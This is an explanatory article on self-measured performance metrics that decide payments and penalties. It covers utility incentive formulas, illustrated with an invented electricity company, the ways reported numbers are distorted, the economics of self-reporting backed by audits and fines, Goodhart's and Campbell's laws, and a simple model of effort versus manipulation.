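# Self-measured performance metrics as the basis for payments and penalties

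## How money comes to depend on numbers the measured party produces

A self-measured metric is a performance number for which the firm or public body being assessed (the measured party) collects, selects or processes the data itself. For example, electricity companies log their own power cuts, and hospitals time their own patients. Such numbers become contentious when the measured party's money depends on them, because that party then helps set its own income. The other party is the payer, which may be a regulator, a government department or a customer.

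This arrangement appears in both regulation and contracts. Under performance-based regulation, a regulator adjusts a firm's allowed revenue, or fines the firm, according to measured results. *Core Sector*, a page from NARUC, the US association of utility regulators, describes it similarly. Under a performance-based contract, the price depends on measured results rather than work done. Neither idea is new, but both have spread. Most US states now apply some kind of incentive mechanism to electricity distributors, and *All Regulation is Incentive Regulation* dates most of this change to the years since about 2015. AI developers, who test their own models for dangerous abilities and report the results, are a recent candidate for the same treatment.

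### From outcome to money

Northvale Electric, an invented company, owns the electricity wires in one region. Its regulator wants customers to spend less time without power and will use financial incentives to encourage this. Five steps link that goal to the money: the outcome, the measurement, the report, the formula and the payment.

The outcome is the time Northvale's customers actually spend without power. It depends partly on the company, which trims trees and keeps repair crews on call, and partly on the weather. For the regulator, this is a hard-to-observe outcome, meaning one that the payer cannot see directly, or can see only late or at high cost. Customers know when their own power went out, but nobody outside the company knows the average time without power.

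Northvale measures its own power cuts. Its control room records when each cut began and ended, its engineers work out how many households lost supply, and its staff decide which cuts count. The usual measure is the System Average Interruption Duration Index, which is calculated by multiplying the length of each cut by the number of customers without power, adding up the products for the year, and dividing the total by the number of customers served. Whited, Woolf and Napoleon (2015), in *Utility Performance Incentive Mechanisms*, a handbook for regulators from the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics, note that few US utilities follow the industry's voluntary standard for reliability figures. Companies may leave out a "major event", such as a storm, but the definition varies from one utility to the next. In Maryland, investor-owned companies left planned outages out of their figures while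 the cooperatives counted them.

Northvale also produces the report. Once a year, the company reduces thousands of log entries to one figure and sends it to the regulator, which does not see the entries unless it asks for them.

The regulator controls the formula, since it chooses the target and the sum at stake, but the company still has some influence. When a regulator bases the target on past performance, a company gains by performing badly until the target is set. If it then performs well, it faces a harder target next time. Economists call this tightening the ratchet effect. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes it in Soviet planning, where a prudent factory director would beat the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25.

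The regulator fully controls only the payment step, in which it raises or lowers the revenue that Northvale may collect from customers the following year, and by then little is left to decide.

Payers accept the measured party's own numbers for practical reasons. The wires, wards and databases are on the measured party's premises, and its staff know what the log entries mean. The data often exist already, and collecting new data costs money, so Whited and colleagues advise regulators to build on what is readily available. How often the data are needed also matters. *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems* (Liaqat, Gallier and colleagues, 2021) studied a payment to English hospitals for vaccinating their staff against influenza. Between 127 and 137 hospital trusts (the public bodies that run hospitals) sent in running totals every month of the season,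 and the law already required them to record each vaccination. An outside body that wanted its own monthly count would have had to send people to every trust.

### The kinds of scheme

The most common design in utility regulation is the reward-and-penalty formula, which American regulators call a performance incentive mechanism. It usually has a target, a dead band within which there is no reward or penalty, a rate, and a cap. Suppose Northvale's regulator sets a target of 100 minutes without power per customer per year, with a dead band of 10 minutes on each side. Beyond the dead band, the reward or penalty is $500,000 per minute, up to a total of $10 million either way.

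| Minutes Northvale reports | Reward (+) or penalty (−) |
|---|---|
| 70 or fewer | +$10 million |
| 80 | +$5 million |
| 90 to 110 | none |
| 112 | −$1 million |
| 124 | −$7 million |
| 130 or more | −$10 million |

In a bad year the true figure is 124 minutes. That is 14 minutes past the band, and the penalty is 14 × $500,000, or $7 million. If Northvale reports 112 instead, it pays $1 million. The 12-minute reduction saves the company $6 million, whether it comes from faster repairs or from an analyst removing minutes from the log.

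The pressure is uneven, however, because each extra minute between 110 and 130 costs the company half a million dollars, while an extra minute inside the dead band or beyond the cap costs nothing. The band is meant to keep companies from being penalized for bad luck, and regulators often set its width at one standard deviation of past performance, a measure of how much results usually vary from year to year. Whited and colleagues warn that a company may let its performance settle at the worse end of the band, since it loses no money there.

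Other formulas change how much money depends on a small difference in performance. Massachusetts has used a modified quadratic formula since 2001, under which penalties rise slowly near the target and faster further from it. In the handbook's example, the maximum penalty is $5 million, payable at two standard deviations from the target, and a utility misses the target by 1.5 standard deviations. The quadratic formula gives a penalty of 1.5² × 0.25 × $5 million, or $2,812,500, compared with $3.75 million under a straight line with the same end points. Under a step formula, a utility receives nothing until its performance reaches a threshold, then receives a lump sum. Another of the handbook's examples sets a $2.5 million reward at half a standard deviation, so the difference between 0.49 and 0.50 is worth the whole amount. Whited and colleagues expect disputes over measurement near such a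 threshold, and perhaps unsafe practices to reach it.

Regulators also choose whether to use rewards, penalties or both. In 2012, Alberta's commission refused to reward utilities for exceeding service standards, reasoning that a monopoly's customers would have to pay for quality they might not want. New York's commission dropped the penalties from its energy-efficiency scheme the same year because the threat of penalties had made target-setting contentious. According to RMI, a US energy research organisation, utilities earned a reward under roughly half of the reward-only schemes in its database in each year from 2021 to 2023. RMI cautions that some targets may be easy to meet, so earning a reward does not necessarily indicate good performance.

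Payment by results is the version that governments use when they buy services. The National Audit Office's *Outcome-based payment schemes* (2015) defines it as a mechanism that makes all or part of the payment depend on the provider achieving outcomes the commissioner specifies, with the provider more or less free to choose its methods. An evidence review, *Effective contracting of employment and health services*, found that the share of payment linked to outcomes ranged from 30 per cent in some American programmes to over 90 per cent in Britain's Work Programme, which paid contractors to get unemployed people into jobs. A payer who leaves the methods to the provider and no longer inspects the work has little besides the number to judge it by.

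Automatic credits pay customers instead of moving money to or from the regulator. Northvale might have to take $50 off the bill of anyone left without power for more than 24 hours. Each customer can check her own case, whereas nobody can check a regional average that way. But the company's log still determines who receives the credit without having to request it.

Finally, an operator may be fined for breaching a limit, such as the maximum amount of a pollutant that a plant may discharge. A limit is a step formula with a single step, so a reading just under it is worth as much to the operator as one far below it.

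The sums vary a good deal. The influenza payment was 0.25 per cent of a trust's healthcare income, about £1.4 million on average. Whited and colleagues put the incentives in Britain's energy-network regulation at roughly 5 per cent of revenue, the largest share they knew of in 2015.

### How a number parts from the truth

Distortion is any gap between the reported number and true performance that comes from the measured party's choices. It excludes innocent errors, such as those caused by a drifting clock, a typing mistake, or new staff following an old procedure. Most of the literature calls distortion "gaming", but writers define that term differently. Whited and colleagues reserve it for shortcuts that reach a target in an unintended way and call altered data "manipulation". Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, count falsified data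 as one form of gaming.

The figures alone are not enough to distinguish error from deliberate distortion. In 2002 the Audit Commission, which audited English health bodies, spot-checked 41 hospital trusts. Bevan and Hood report that it found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Three is probably a minimum, since careful falsification leaves little evidence, but the gap between 19 and three is a reason not to assume that every wrong figure is deliberate.

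*Selection* means choosing which cases, tests or runs to count. A garage does this when it gives the feedback card only to customers who look pleased. Surgeons can do it by choosing which patients to operate on. Where death rates are about 2 per cent, one extra death greatly changes a surgeon's yearly figure, and Bevan and Hood cite what they call anecdotal evidence that publishing the figures made surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients.

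In *reclassification*, the measured party keeps a case in its records but moves it to a category that makes its results look better. A shop that records returns of faulty kettles as "customer changed her mind" lowers its reported fault rate while selling just as many faulty kettles. When English hospitals were required to get emergency patients into a bed within 12 hours of admission, they put trolleys in hallways and designated them as beds.

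Measured parties can also manipulate *timing*. Staff at burger counters sometimes stop the clock early by clearing an order from the screen before handing over the food. Some hospitals in England started the clock late by keeping patients waiting in ambulances outside until the emergency department was confident of dealing with them within the four-hour limit. Others drafted in extra staff for the period in which the government took its measurements.

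*Effort aimed only at what is measured* can harm unmeasured work even when the reported number is accurate. A teacher, for example, may drill past papers and drop everything that will not be in the exam. One large English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think that figure is too low.

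*Falsification* is entering or reporting data known to be false, as when a cleaner initials the rota for rounds he never made. English ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence in a third of the services that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. In accurate records, the number of responses tails off unevenly as the minutes pass, but the suspect records had a spike at eight minutes and fewer responses than expected just after.

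It is not always clear whether someone is exploiting a vague rule or falsifying a record. A nurse who stops the clock when the doctor signs the discharge form may be exploiting a vague rule. If the rule says that the clock runs until the patient leaves, and she can see him still on the bed, she is falsifying the record.

### Performing better and reporting better

Every scheme of this kind therefore creates an incentive to report better as well as to perform better. The incentive to report better is not always harmful. Liaqat and colleagues point out that a payment may prompt an organisation to collect its data more diligently, so that the number improves because the records are more accurate.

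Both incentives were at work in New Zealand's hospitals. In 2009 the government set a target that 95 per cent of emergency patients should be admitted, discharged or transferred within six hours. Tenbensel and colleagues examined records from four hospitals for 2007 to 2012. At the hospital with the worst starting point, the share within the limit rose from 55.5 to 97.8 per cent. To look for distortion, they checked how many patients with recorded stays of 360 to 369 minutes had stays of exactly 360 minutes, the longest that met the target. About one in ten would be expected by chance, but at one hospital the share reached 24 per cent in 2011. Interviewees at the hospitals also spoke of stopping the clock early, although the interviewer had not asked about it.

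Hospitals first made real improvements in how they handled patients. Distortion grew later, as they opened or enlarged short-stay units into which they could move anyone close to the time limit. According to Tenbensel and colleagues, this was possible because nobody independently checked the recorded times. The pressure in New Zealand came from publicity and the health minister, not from payments, so the case is direct evidence about targets in general but only indirect evidence about payments.

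A payer who knows only that a target was reported as met cannot tell how the organisation responded to the incentives. Bevan and Hood list four possibilities: all is well; performance is good where it is measured but has suffered where it is not; the organisation has met the target in a way that defeats its purpose; or it has missed the target and hidden this in the data. A second source of information helps but seldom settles which of these happened. In 2004/05, official figures put the share of English emergency patients dealt with within four hours at 96 per cent, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey reported this. Distorted data and patients' faulty memories may each explain part of the 19-point gap.

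People disagree about what payers should do about this. Some think the measured party should keep measuring, under audits and fines that make false reports unprofitable on average. Others think payers should tie little or no money to any number the measured party can alter. A third group thinks someone else should do the measuring.

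## The case for self-measurement backed by audits and fines

Defenders of self-measurement accept that a firm may lie when lying is profitable. They propose that the payer check a fraction of the reports and heavily penalize firms for false ones, so that nobody has to measure everything twice.

Most countries collect income tax through self-reporting backed by audits and fines. *Audits as Signals* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014), a law-review article on enforcement, gives other American examples: banks report their capital to regulators, drug companies report adverse reactions, and employers must report a death at work within eight hours. In all these cases, the reporting party knows the facts first, and the authority would have to spend a good deal to find them out on its own.

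### Why reports save money

The basic economic argument comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), which compares an authority that must find every violator itself with one that lets violators report themselves.

In a hypothetical example, an authority oversees 1,000 factories that could save money by dumping waste. An inspection costs the authority $20,000 and always shows whether a factory dumps. The authority inspects one factory in ten, at random, and fines each dumper it finds $1 million. Dumping therefore carries an expected fine of $100,000, and a factory dumps if it saves at least that much. If 300 factories dump, the authority spends $2 million on 100 inspections, finds about 30 dumpers and collects about $30 million in fines.

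The authority now offers to skip inspecting any factory that admits dumping and pays $100,000. A factory that dumps and stays silent still faces a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine. Admitting it costs no more than staying silent does on average, so the 300 factories that dump report it. (If they hesitate, the authority can charge slightly less.) The same factories dump as before, because dumping still costs them $100,000, and the authority still collects $30 million. But it now has only 700 silent factories to sample, so it needs 70 inspections instead of 100 and saves $600,000.

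In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a violator who reports pays *r*, while one who stays silent is inspected with probability *p* and then fined *s*. A violator reports if *r* is no more than *ps*, the expected fine for staying silent. If the authority sets *r* equal to *ps*, it deters violations as much as it would without self-reporting, and it no longer has to inspect the violators because they report.

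Self-reporting also removes risk, because a violator who reports pays a fixed sum. A small firm might willingly pay more than $100,000 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million. Similarly, if the law threatens prison for those who conceal a violation, the threat persuades people to report, and few or none of them go to prison.

In the model, some enforcement is always worthwhile when factories can report their own violations, even if inspections cost so much that the best policy without self-reports would be to make none. At a very low inspection rate, the fine for admitting a violation is also very low, so almost every violator admits and few factories remain to inspect.

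Arun Malik's 1993 paper on randomly varying pollution independently reached a related result. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, credit both papers with showing that self-reporting can achieve a given level of compliance at lower cost, because the authority need not audit those who confess. But Malik allowed for inspections that miss real violations or find false ones, and for penalties that cost money to collect. Under those conditions, self-reporting does not necessarily reduce the cost of regulation, according to Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2007) in *Optimal Monitoring to Implement Clean Technologies When Pollution Is Random*.

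In the factory example, the authority used to collect 30 payments and now collects 300. In Kaplow and Shavell's version of the problem, each violator who reports saves the authority *pc*, where *c* is the cost of an inspection, but adds (1 − *p*)*d*, where *d* is the cost of collecting one payment. Here *pc* is $2,000, so self-reporting saves the authority money only if collecting a payment costs less than about $2,200.

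The saving also depends on how the authority finds violations. A police officer at a junction sees every illegal left turn, and she has to stand there even if some drivers confess in advance. Self-reporting helps most when the authority has to examine cases one at a time to learn the truth, as a payer usually does when the outcome is hard to observe.

### The honest-reporting condition

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the enforcement authority can choose how much someone pays after admitting a violation. A payer with a performance formula has usually fixed that amount already. Under its formula, Northvale Electric owes $8 million in a year when the true figure is 126 minutes, but nothing if it reports 110. The regulator therefore has to make Northvale's expected payment after a false report higher than the $8 million it would owe for an honest one.

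Let *G* be the gain from the false report, here $8 million, and *p* the detection probability, meaning the chance that someone discovers the falsehood and proves it. If the lie succeeds, Northvale keeps *G*. If it fails, Northvale repays *G* and pays a fine *F* on top. The average result of lying is therefore

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*.

Honesty pays when this is zero or less, which is the same as saying that *p*(*G* + *F*) must be at least *G*. Solving for the fine gives

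*F* ≥ *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The fine must be at least $8 million × 0.9/0.1, or $72 million, if *p* is 0.1, but only $8 million if *p* is 0.5.

| Detection probability | Smallest fine that makes honesty pay, on a gain of $8 million |
|---|---|
| 5% | $152 million |
| 10% | $72 million |
| 25% | $24 million |
| 50% | $8 million |
| 80% | $2 million |

The required fine falls steeply at first as the chance of detection rises, so a payer with weak audits gains a lot from improving them somewhat. Raising that chance from 5 to 10 per cent cuts the fine by $80 million, while raising it from 50 to 80 per cent cuts it by only $6 million.

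Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo derive a condition of the same form for a tax on pollution. A firm pays a tax *t* on each unit it reports and a penalty *θ*, which includes the unpaid tax, on each unreported unit an inspector finds. It reports honestly only if the chance of inspection is at least *t*/*θ*. With a tax of $10 and a penalty of $40, that is one report in four. The chance must be at least this high for *every* figure below the true one, because otherwise the firm will report a low figure that is checked less often.

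How often to audit each figure is a problem Kaplow and Shavell also solved. Nobody lies to look worse, so the authority should most often check those who report the best conduct, and it need not check those who admit the worst. For a report that obliges the firm to pay *r*, the lowest sufficient audit rate is

(*R* − *r*)/(*S* − *r*),

where *R* is the largest payment on the schedule and *S* is the most the authority can take from the firm in total. Northvale's largest penalty is $10 million. If its regulator could take up to $100 million, and leaving rewards aside, it would audit 10 per cent of reports inside the dead band, about 3 per cent of reports of 124 minutes, and no reports of 130 minutes or more.

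### What breaks the condition

**Limits on fines.** A legislature usually sets the largest fine a regulator may impose, seldom with this arithmetic in mind. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, notes that the American water and air laws of the time capped fines for falsified self-monitoring records at $10,000, though individuals could also be imprisoned. If a firm gains $8 million by misreporting, a $10,000 fine makes honesty more profitable than misreporting only if the chance of detection is above 99.8 per cent.

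A firm's assets also limit how much a fine can take, since nobody can collect $72 million from a contractor worth $20 million. The owners of a nearly insolvent firm have even less to lose, so fines may have the least effect on the firms most tempted to inflate their results.

The condition assumes that Northvale is one person who both takes the gain and bears the fine. In practice, an outage analyst alters the log, a manager collects the bonus, and shareholders pay the fine, perhaps after the analyst and manager have left. A manager who receives $40,000 for meeting the target, and would only have to give it back if the truth came out, has a personal *F* of zero. For her, the condition holds only when detection is certain, however much the company might pay.

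One answer is to punish individuals, as the laws Harford describes allowed. Another is to protect whistleblowers, because the people who work with a log are best placed to detect that it is false. Suppose an audit has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the lie and, independently, there is a 30 per cent chance that a colleague reports it. The chance that both fail is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent, so the probability of detection rises to 37 per cent and the necessary fine falls from $72 million to about $13.6 million. Whether colleagues report that often depends on how they are treated afterwards. Cash rewards can partly compensate for the risk of retaliation, but they may deter people who dislike being paid to inform on a workmate.

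If the scheme works, every report is true and every audit confirms it. After ten clean years, a finance ministry will reasonably ask why it pays for audits that never find anything. If it cuts them, *p* falls and lying becomes profitable again. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo avoid this problem by assuming that the authority announces its inspection policy first and can keep to it. Kotowski and colleagues think that many enforcement bodies come closer to maximizing revenue than compliance, partly because officials need arrests, convictions or fines to show that they are doing their jobs. Auditors judged that way have little reason to keep checking honest firms.

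Defenders reply that the payer should not let the auditor decide which reports to audit, or how many. A statute or contract can fix the share of reports to audit, fund the audits in advance, and require that cases be chosen at random. Random selection also addresses the weak point in the *t*/*θ* rule, because the measured party cannot pick a figure that nobody will check. A clean audit then counts as evidence that the deterrent is working, although clean audits are harder to use than convictions to justify a budget.

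A measured party decides whether to lie based on how likely it thinks it is to be caught, which may differ from the true probability. Kotowski and colleagues study authorities that differ in how well they can audit, when the people they oversee cannot tell strong authorities from weak ones. A weak authority may then deter lies by imitating a strong one. They note that the US tax service publicizes several fraud cases just before the April filing deadline. But they also observe that a large organization facing frequent audits may learn how good the auditors are. An electricity company deals with the same regulator every year, so bluffing is likely to work less well on it than on an ordinary taxpayer.

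An audit helps only if it can establish what really happened, which is difficult when outcomes are noisy. If Northvale's regulator audits half of all reports but can prove only one in five of the lies it audits, the detection probability is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent, and the necessary fine is back at $72 million. Auditors may be able to establish when the power came back by checking an outage log against repair crews' timesheets, but they have no similar record to show whether a training course caused someone to find work.

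Noise also puts honest firms at risk. Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to inspections that sometimes clear the guilty or condemn the innocent. In this version, all the guilty have already confessed, so the authority punishes only the innocent for false reports. If an audit reaches 10 per cent of honest firms and wrongly condemns 2 per cent of those, a fine of $72 million costs each honest firm an average of $144,000 a year, and nearly all of that falls on the few that are condemned. A court aware of this will want stronger proof before it imposes such a fine, and requiring stronger proof lowers *p*.

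In the model, errors nonetheless make self-reporting more attractive compared with inspection alone. Errors mean that both systems need more inspections to achieve the same deterrence, so not having to inspect those who confess saves more. This does not help a payer when the parties being measured refuse to confess. A partial remedy is to punish people for altering records instead of for misreporting outcomes, because an auditor can sometimes prove that someone changed a log without knowing the correct entry.

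### Leniency, and lies that penalties do not stop

Large fines for false reports are meant to prevent lying, but they also give a firm a reason to stay silent when it discovers that its own staff falsified last year's figures. Leniency for voluntary disclosure addresses this in the same way as the offer to the dumping factories, because a firm that comes forward pays no more than it would on average by staying silent.

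The reduction in the fine for self-reporting has to be much larger than most people would expect. Kaplow and Shavell put it at *s*(1 − *p*), where *s* is the fine and *p* is the probability of detection, so it is 90 per cent of the fine when that probability is 10 per cent. A regulator who takes a quarter off a $1,000 fine under those conditions is asking a firm to pay $750 to avoid an expected fine of $100. Kaplow and Shavell think that real discounts are often this modest, even where punishment is far from certain, and that larger ones would bring in more reports. The discount should also shrink as the authority gathers evidence, from a large one for someone who confesses before it has any to a small one for someone who confesses when it already has most of it.

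The same reasoning applies after the fact, when Northvale has wrongly kept $8 million and faces a 10 per cent chance of having to repay it and pay a $72 million fine. The expected cost of silence is 0.1 × $80 million, or $8 million. To make disclosure no worse than silence, the regulator must waive the whole fine and ask only for the money back. This offer does not make lying attractive, because a firm that lies and then confesses gains nothing.

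Defenders can use a similar argument against the objection about capped fines. Suppose a regulator can take at most $20 million from a firm and detects one lie in ten. A firm that lies then expects to lose $2 million, whatever the official penalty for poor performance. If the regulator lowers that penalty from $8 million to $2 million, it gets honest reports without weakening deterrence for firms that would have lied. It does weaken deterrence for firms that would have reported honestly on principle, because the penalty they face for poor performance falls by three-quarters. A regulator cannot easily tell which kind of firm it is dealing with.

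*Truth or Consequences?* (Livernois and McKenna, 1996) extends this reasoning to the puzzle of why such a large share of firms meet pollution standards although the expected penalties are low. In its model, firms have a duty to self-report and the regulator has enforcement powers. Lower fines for breaking the standard can then produce more compliance, because a smaller fine makes a breach cheaper to admit and the regulator can act on breaches it would otherwise have missed.

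Early disclosure can have benefits of its own. Kaplow and Shavell point out that reporting a toxic spill promptly may allow someone to limit the damage. Rablen and Samuel report two related results from work by Robert Innes. The first is that firms that report themselves always clean up, whereas without self-reporting they do so only if caught. The second is that firms spend less on avoiding detection when there is self-reporting. The nearest equivalent for performance metrics is a hospital that admits its waiting times are bad early enough for others to send help.

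Some violators will stay silent even under a well-designed scheme. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that a firm may underestimate its chance of being caught, may not realize that it has broken a rule, or may know that its own violation is unlikely to be detected. The last possibility matters most here, because a firm that designed the database knows which entries nobody can check.

Salas (2019), in *Penalizing Lies and Optimal Monitoring*, replies that a payer does not need full honesty to benefit. He finds that an authority that asks for reports and penalizes the lies it detects can bring behaviour closer to the ideal and raise welfare, whatever the inspection rate or scale of sanctions. If Northvale lies about $8 million and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the lie costs it $800,000 on average without a fine. A $20 million fine raises the average to 0.1 × $28 million, or $2.8 million.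 Northvale still lies, since the truth would cost it $8 million, but it now has a stronger reason to restore power faster and so owe less. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo similarly find that the cheapest way to get a firm to adopt clean technology is to inspect all reports below a cut-off at the same rate and none above it. A firm with very high emissions can then report the cut-off figure and escape inspection. The authority tolerates this because it cares more about the technology than about accurate reports.

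That reply is good enough for a payer who only wants better performance, but it is less helpful to one who also needs the number itself, for example to set next year's target or warn the public. Self-reporting also may not improve behaviour. In Rablen and Samuel's model, self-reporting always makes society as a whole better off if the regulator cannot change the number of competitors, but compliance may rise or fall. It falls in concentrated markets when an audit costs the same regardless of the firm's size, and in competitive markets when the cost grows with the firm.

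A payer who cannot raise the detection probability or the fine can still control how much money depends on the reported number. The condition for honest reporting can be rearranged as *G* ≤ *pF*/(1 − *p*), where *G* is the gain from a false report, *p* is the detection probability and *F* is the fine. If auditors prove one lie in ten and the law caps the fine at $9 million, honesty pays only if a false report would gain at most $1 million.

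## The case for tying little or no money to numbers the measured party can alter

Supporters of audits would reduce the money at stake only when they cannot raise the fine or the chance of detection. Other critics of these schemes would reduce it from the start. They argue that tying a lot of money to a self-measured metric tempts a firm to improve the number instead of the performance, and also makes it neglect work that nobody measures. Audits don't prevent that neglect, because a firm can neglect unmeasured work and still report an accurate figure.

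### How pay draws effort from unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employers so often pay fixed wages when economic theory recommended paying for results. One of their examples is a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether he finishes on time but cannot measure his courtesy or attention to detail. Contracts for this work seldom include a bonus for punctuality, although delays are common and can be very disruptive.

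Suppose the builder is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed fee and does not mind how he divides them. The owner asks for 25 hours of careful work and 15 hours spent keeping to the schedule, and he agrees. She then offers a small bonus for speed. An extra hour of care still earns him nothing, so he spends all his hours on speed. If a careless job is worthless to her, she would have been better off paying only the fixed fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that under these assumptions the best contract has no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

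This result is extreme because the builder finds the two kinds of work interchangeable and the job has no value without care. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If the payer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

*B*₁ − *dB*₂,

where *B*₁ is the value of a unit of measured effort, *B*₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured effort, and *d* is the amount of unmeasured effort that each measured unit displaces. Suppose Northvale Electric's crews can either restore power or inspect poles, an hour of either is worth $100, and each extra hour of restoration displaces 0.6 hours of inspection. The regulator should then pay $40 for an hour of restoration, not $100. But if doing one task makes the other easier, *d* is negative and the best rate is above $100. Strong pay for teaching basic skills, for example, would be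 less worrying if pupils who had mastered them were also easier to teach to think critically.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find patterns in business that fit the theory. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, pay royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and keep the rest. Managers of similar restaurants owned by the chain typically receive no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses part of its long-term value, whereas a manager on commission could raise this year's sales at the chain's expense. This support is only indirect, since managers may also prefer the lower risk of a salary.

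### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. Each chose the measure of money whose relationship with incomes had been most stable. An earlier Bank of England study had found the equations for this relationship accurate enough to guide policy, and Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* re-examined that finding with newer data. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

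Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a stable pattern in the data tends to break down once an authority relies on it to control something. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it a more general form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

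The relationship could fail without anyone falsifying a figure. McIntyre (2000) quotes a reference book's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset, which changes what a given measure of money includes. Goodhart also points out that an authority that has set a target often wants to show that it has succeeded, so it may tolerate manipulation by those it regulates. This is a reason not to rely on audits.

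Campbell's law comes from research on social programmes. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He presented a version of his paper in Hungary in 1974 and published it in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976).

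Campbell, who describes his evidence as mostly anecdotal, gives the example of Chicago, where officials took elaborate precautions against fraud in elections but few in the census. People still trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power depended on votes, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. If he was right about the cause, the precautions in elections did not make up for the greater incentive to cheat.

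Police forces judged on the share of crimes they solved are an example of the second kind of harm. Officers could raise the figure by not recording complaints, which was hard to detect because there was no independent record of them. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence if he confessed to other unsolved burglaries, including some he may not have committed. In Texarkana, a school programme paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on it. Campbell believed that such tests could be good indicators under normal teaching but lost their value when the score became the goal.

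### A model of effort and manipulation

A small model shows how much weaker the pay should be. A firm chooses its real effort *e* and the amount of manipulation *m*, and reports *e* + *m*. The payer sees only the total and pays *b* for each reported unit, plus or minus a fixed fee. Real effort costs the firm *e*²/2 and manipulation costs it *km*²/2, where *k* measures how expensive manipulation is. The firm therefore chooses *e* and *m* to maximize

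*b*(*e* + *m*) − *e*²/2 − *km*²/2.

The measured party adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which gives *e* = *b*. It does the same with manipulation, whose next unit costs *km*, so *m* = *b*/*k*.

Let each unit of real effort be worth 1 to the payer, and each unit of manipulation be worth nothing. Payments cancel out when the two parties' gains are added together, because whatever the payer loses the firm receives. The total surplus is therefore the value of the effort minus both costs:

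*e* − *e*²/2 − *km*²/2 = *b* − *b*²/2 − *b*²/(2*k*).

Raising *b* slightly changes the surplus at a rate of 1 − *b* − *b*/*k*. Setting this to zero gives the best rate:

*b* = *k*/(1 + *k*).

If manipulation were impossible, the best rate would be 1, the full value of effort, and the surplus would be 0.5.

| *k* | Best rate *b* | Effort | Manipulation | Reported number | Surplus at best rate | Surplus if *b* = 1 |
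|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.10 | −1.5 |

Paying the full value does little harm when manipulation is expensive, but it is worse than no scheme when manipulation is cheap, because the firm then spends far more on manipulation than its extra effort is worth. If a minute without power costs Northvale's customers $500,000 in total and *k* is 1, the regulator should offer $250,000 per minute.

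All three firms also report exactly 1, although their real performance ranges from 0.8 to 0.2. A payer who sets the best rate for each firm therefore learns nothing from comparing their reports. Lowering the rate *b* doesn't make a report proportionally more accurate either. It shrinks real performance and manipulation by the same proportion, so manipulation still makes up 1/(1 + *k*) of the reported number. Weak pay limits the waste, but a payer who needs a true number has to raise *k* or find another source.

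These results depend on several assumptions. One is that costs are squared, which makes the first bit of manipulation almost free, so any positive rate produces some. If every unit of manipulation cost at least 0.3, a payer could offer a rate of 0.3 and get honest reports. Another is that the costs of manipulation and real effort are separate, so manipulating more does not make real effort harder or easier. Capponi, Cvitanic and Yolcu study a different model, in which a manager who can do both does more of each than a manager who can do only one.

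Because the payer knows *k*, it can predict the exaggeration and reduce the fixed fee to match, so it wastes resources but does not overpay. A payer who underestimates how easy manipulation is will also overpay.

The model leaves out luck and unmeasured tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manipulation can weaken the best incentives in exactly the same way as a firm's dislike of risk. The two effects add up. If the loss from bearing the risk of a noisy measure equals the loss from manipulation when *k* is 1, the best rate falls from a half to a third. Unmeasured tasks that compete for the same effort would lower it further.

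In the dispute with supporters of audits, the most important assumption is that manipulation uses up real resources, such as analysts' hours or the time ambulances spend queuing outside a hospital. A fine only moves money, so if fines paid to the payer were the firm's only cost of manipulation and audits were free, the best rate would go back to 1, although the reports would still be false. Audits may also raise *k*. Moving it from 0.25 to 4 would let the payer raise the rate from 0.2 to 0.8, so the two approaches can work together.

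### The shape of weaker pay

Economists have also asked whether the link between pay and performance should be equally weak at every level of performance. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, study a party with an uncertain income who dislikes risk and a second party who does not mind it. If nobody could falsify the income, the second party could take on all the risk, with payments between them changing dollar for dollar with the income. When the first party can falsify it at a cost, the best contract that prevents falsification usually keeps the payment constant over a lower range of incomes and raises it by less than a dollar per dollar above that range.

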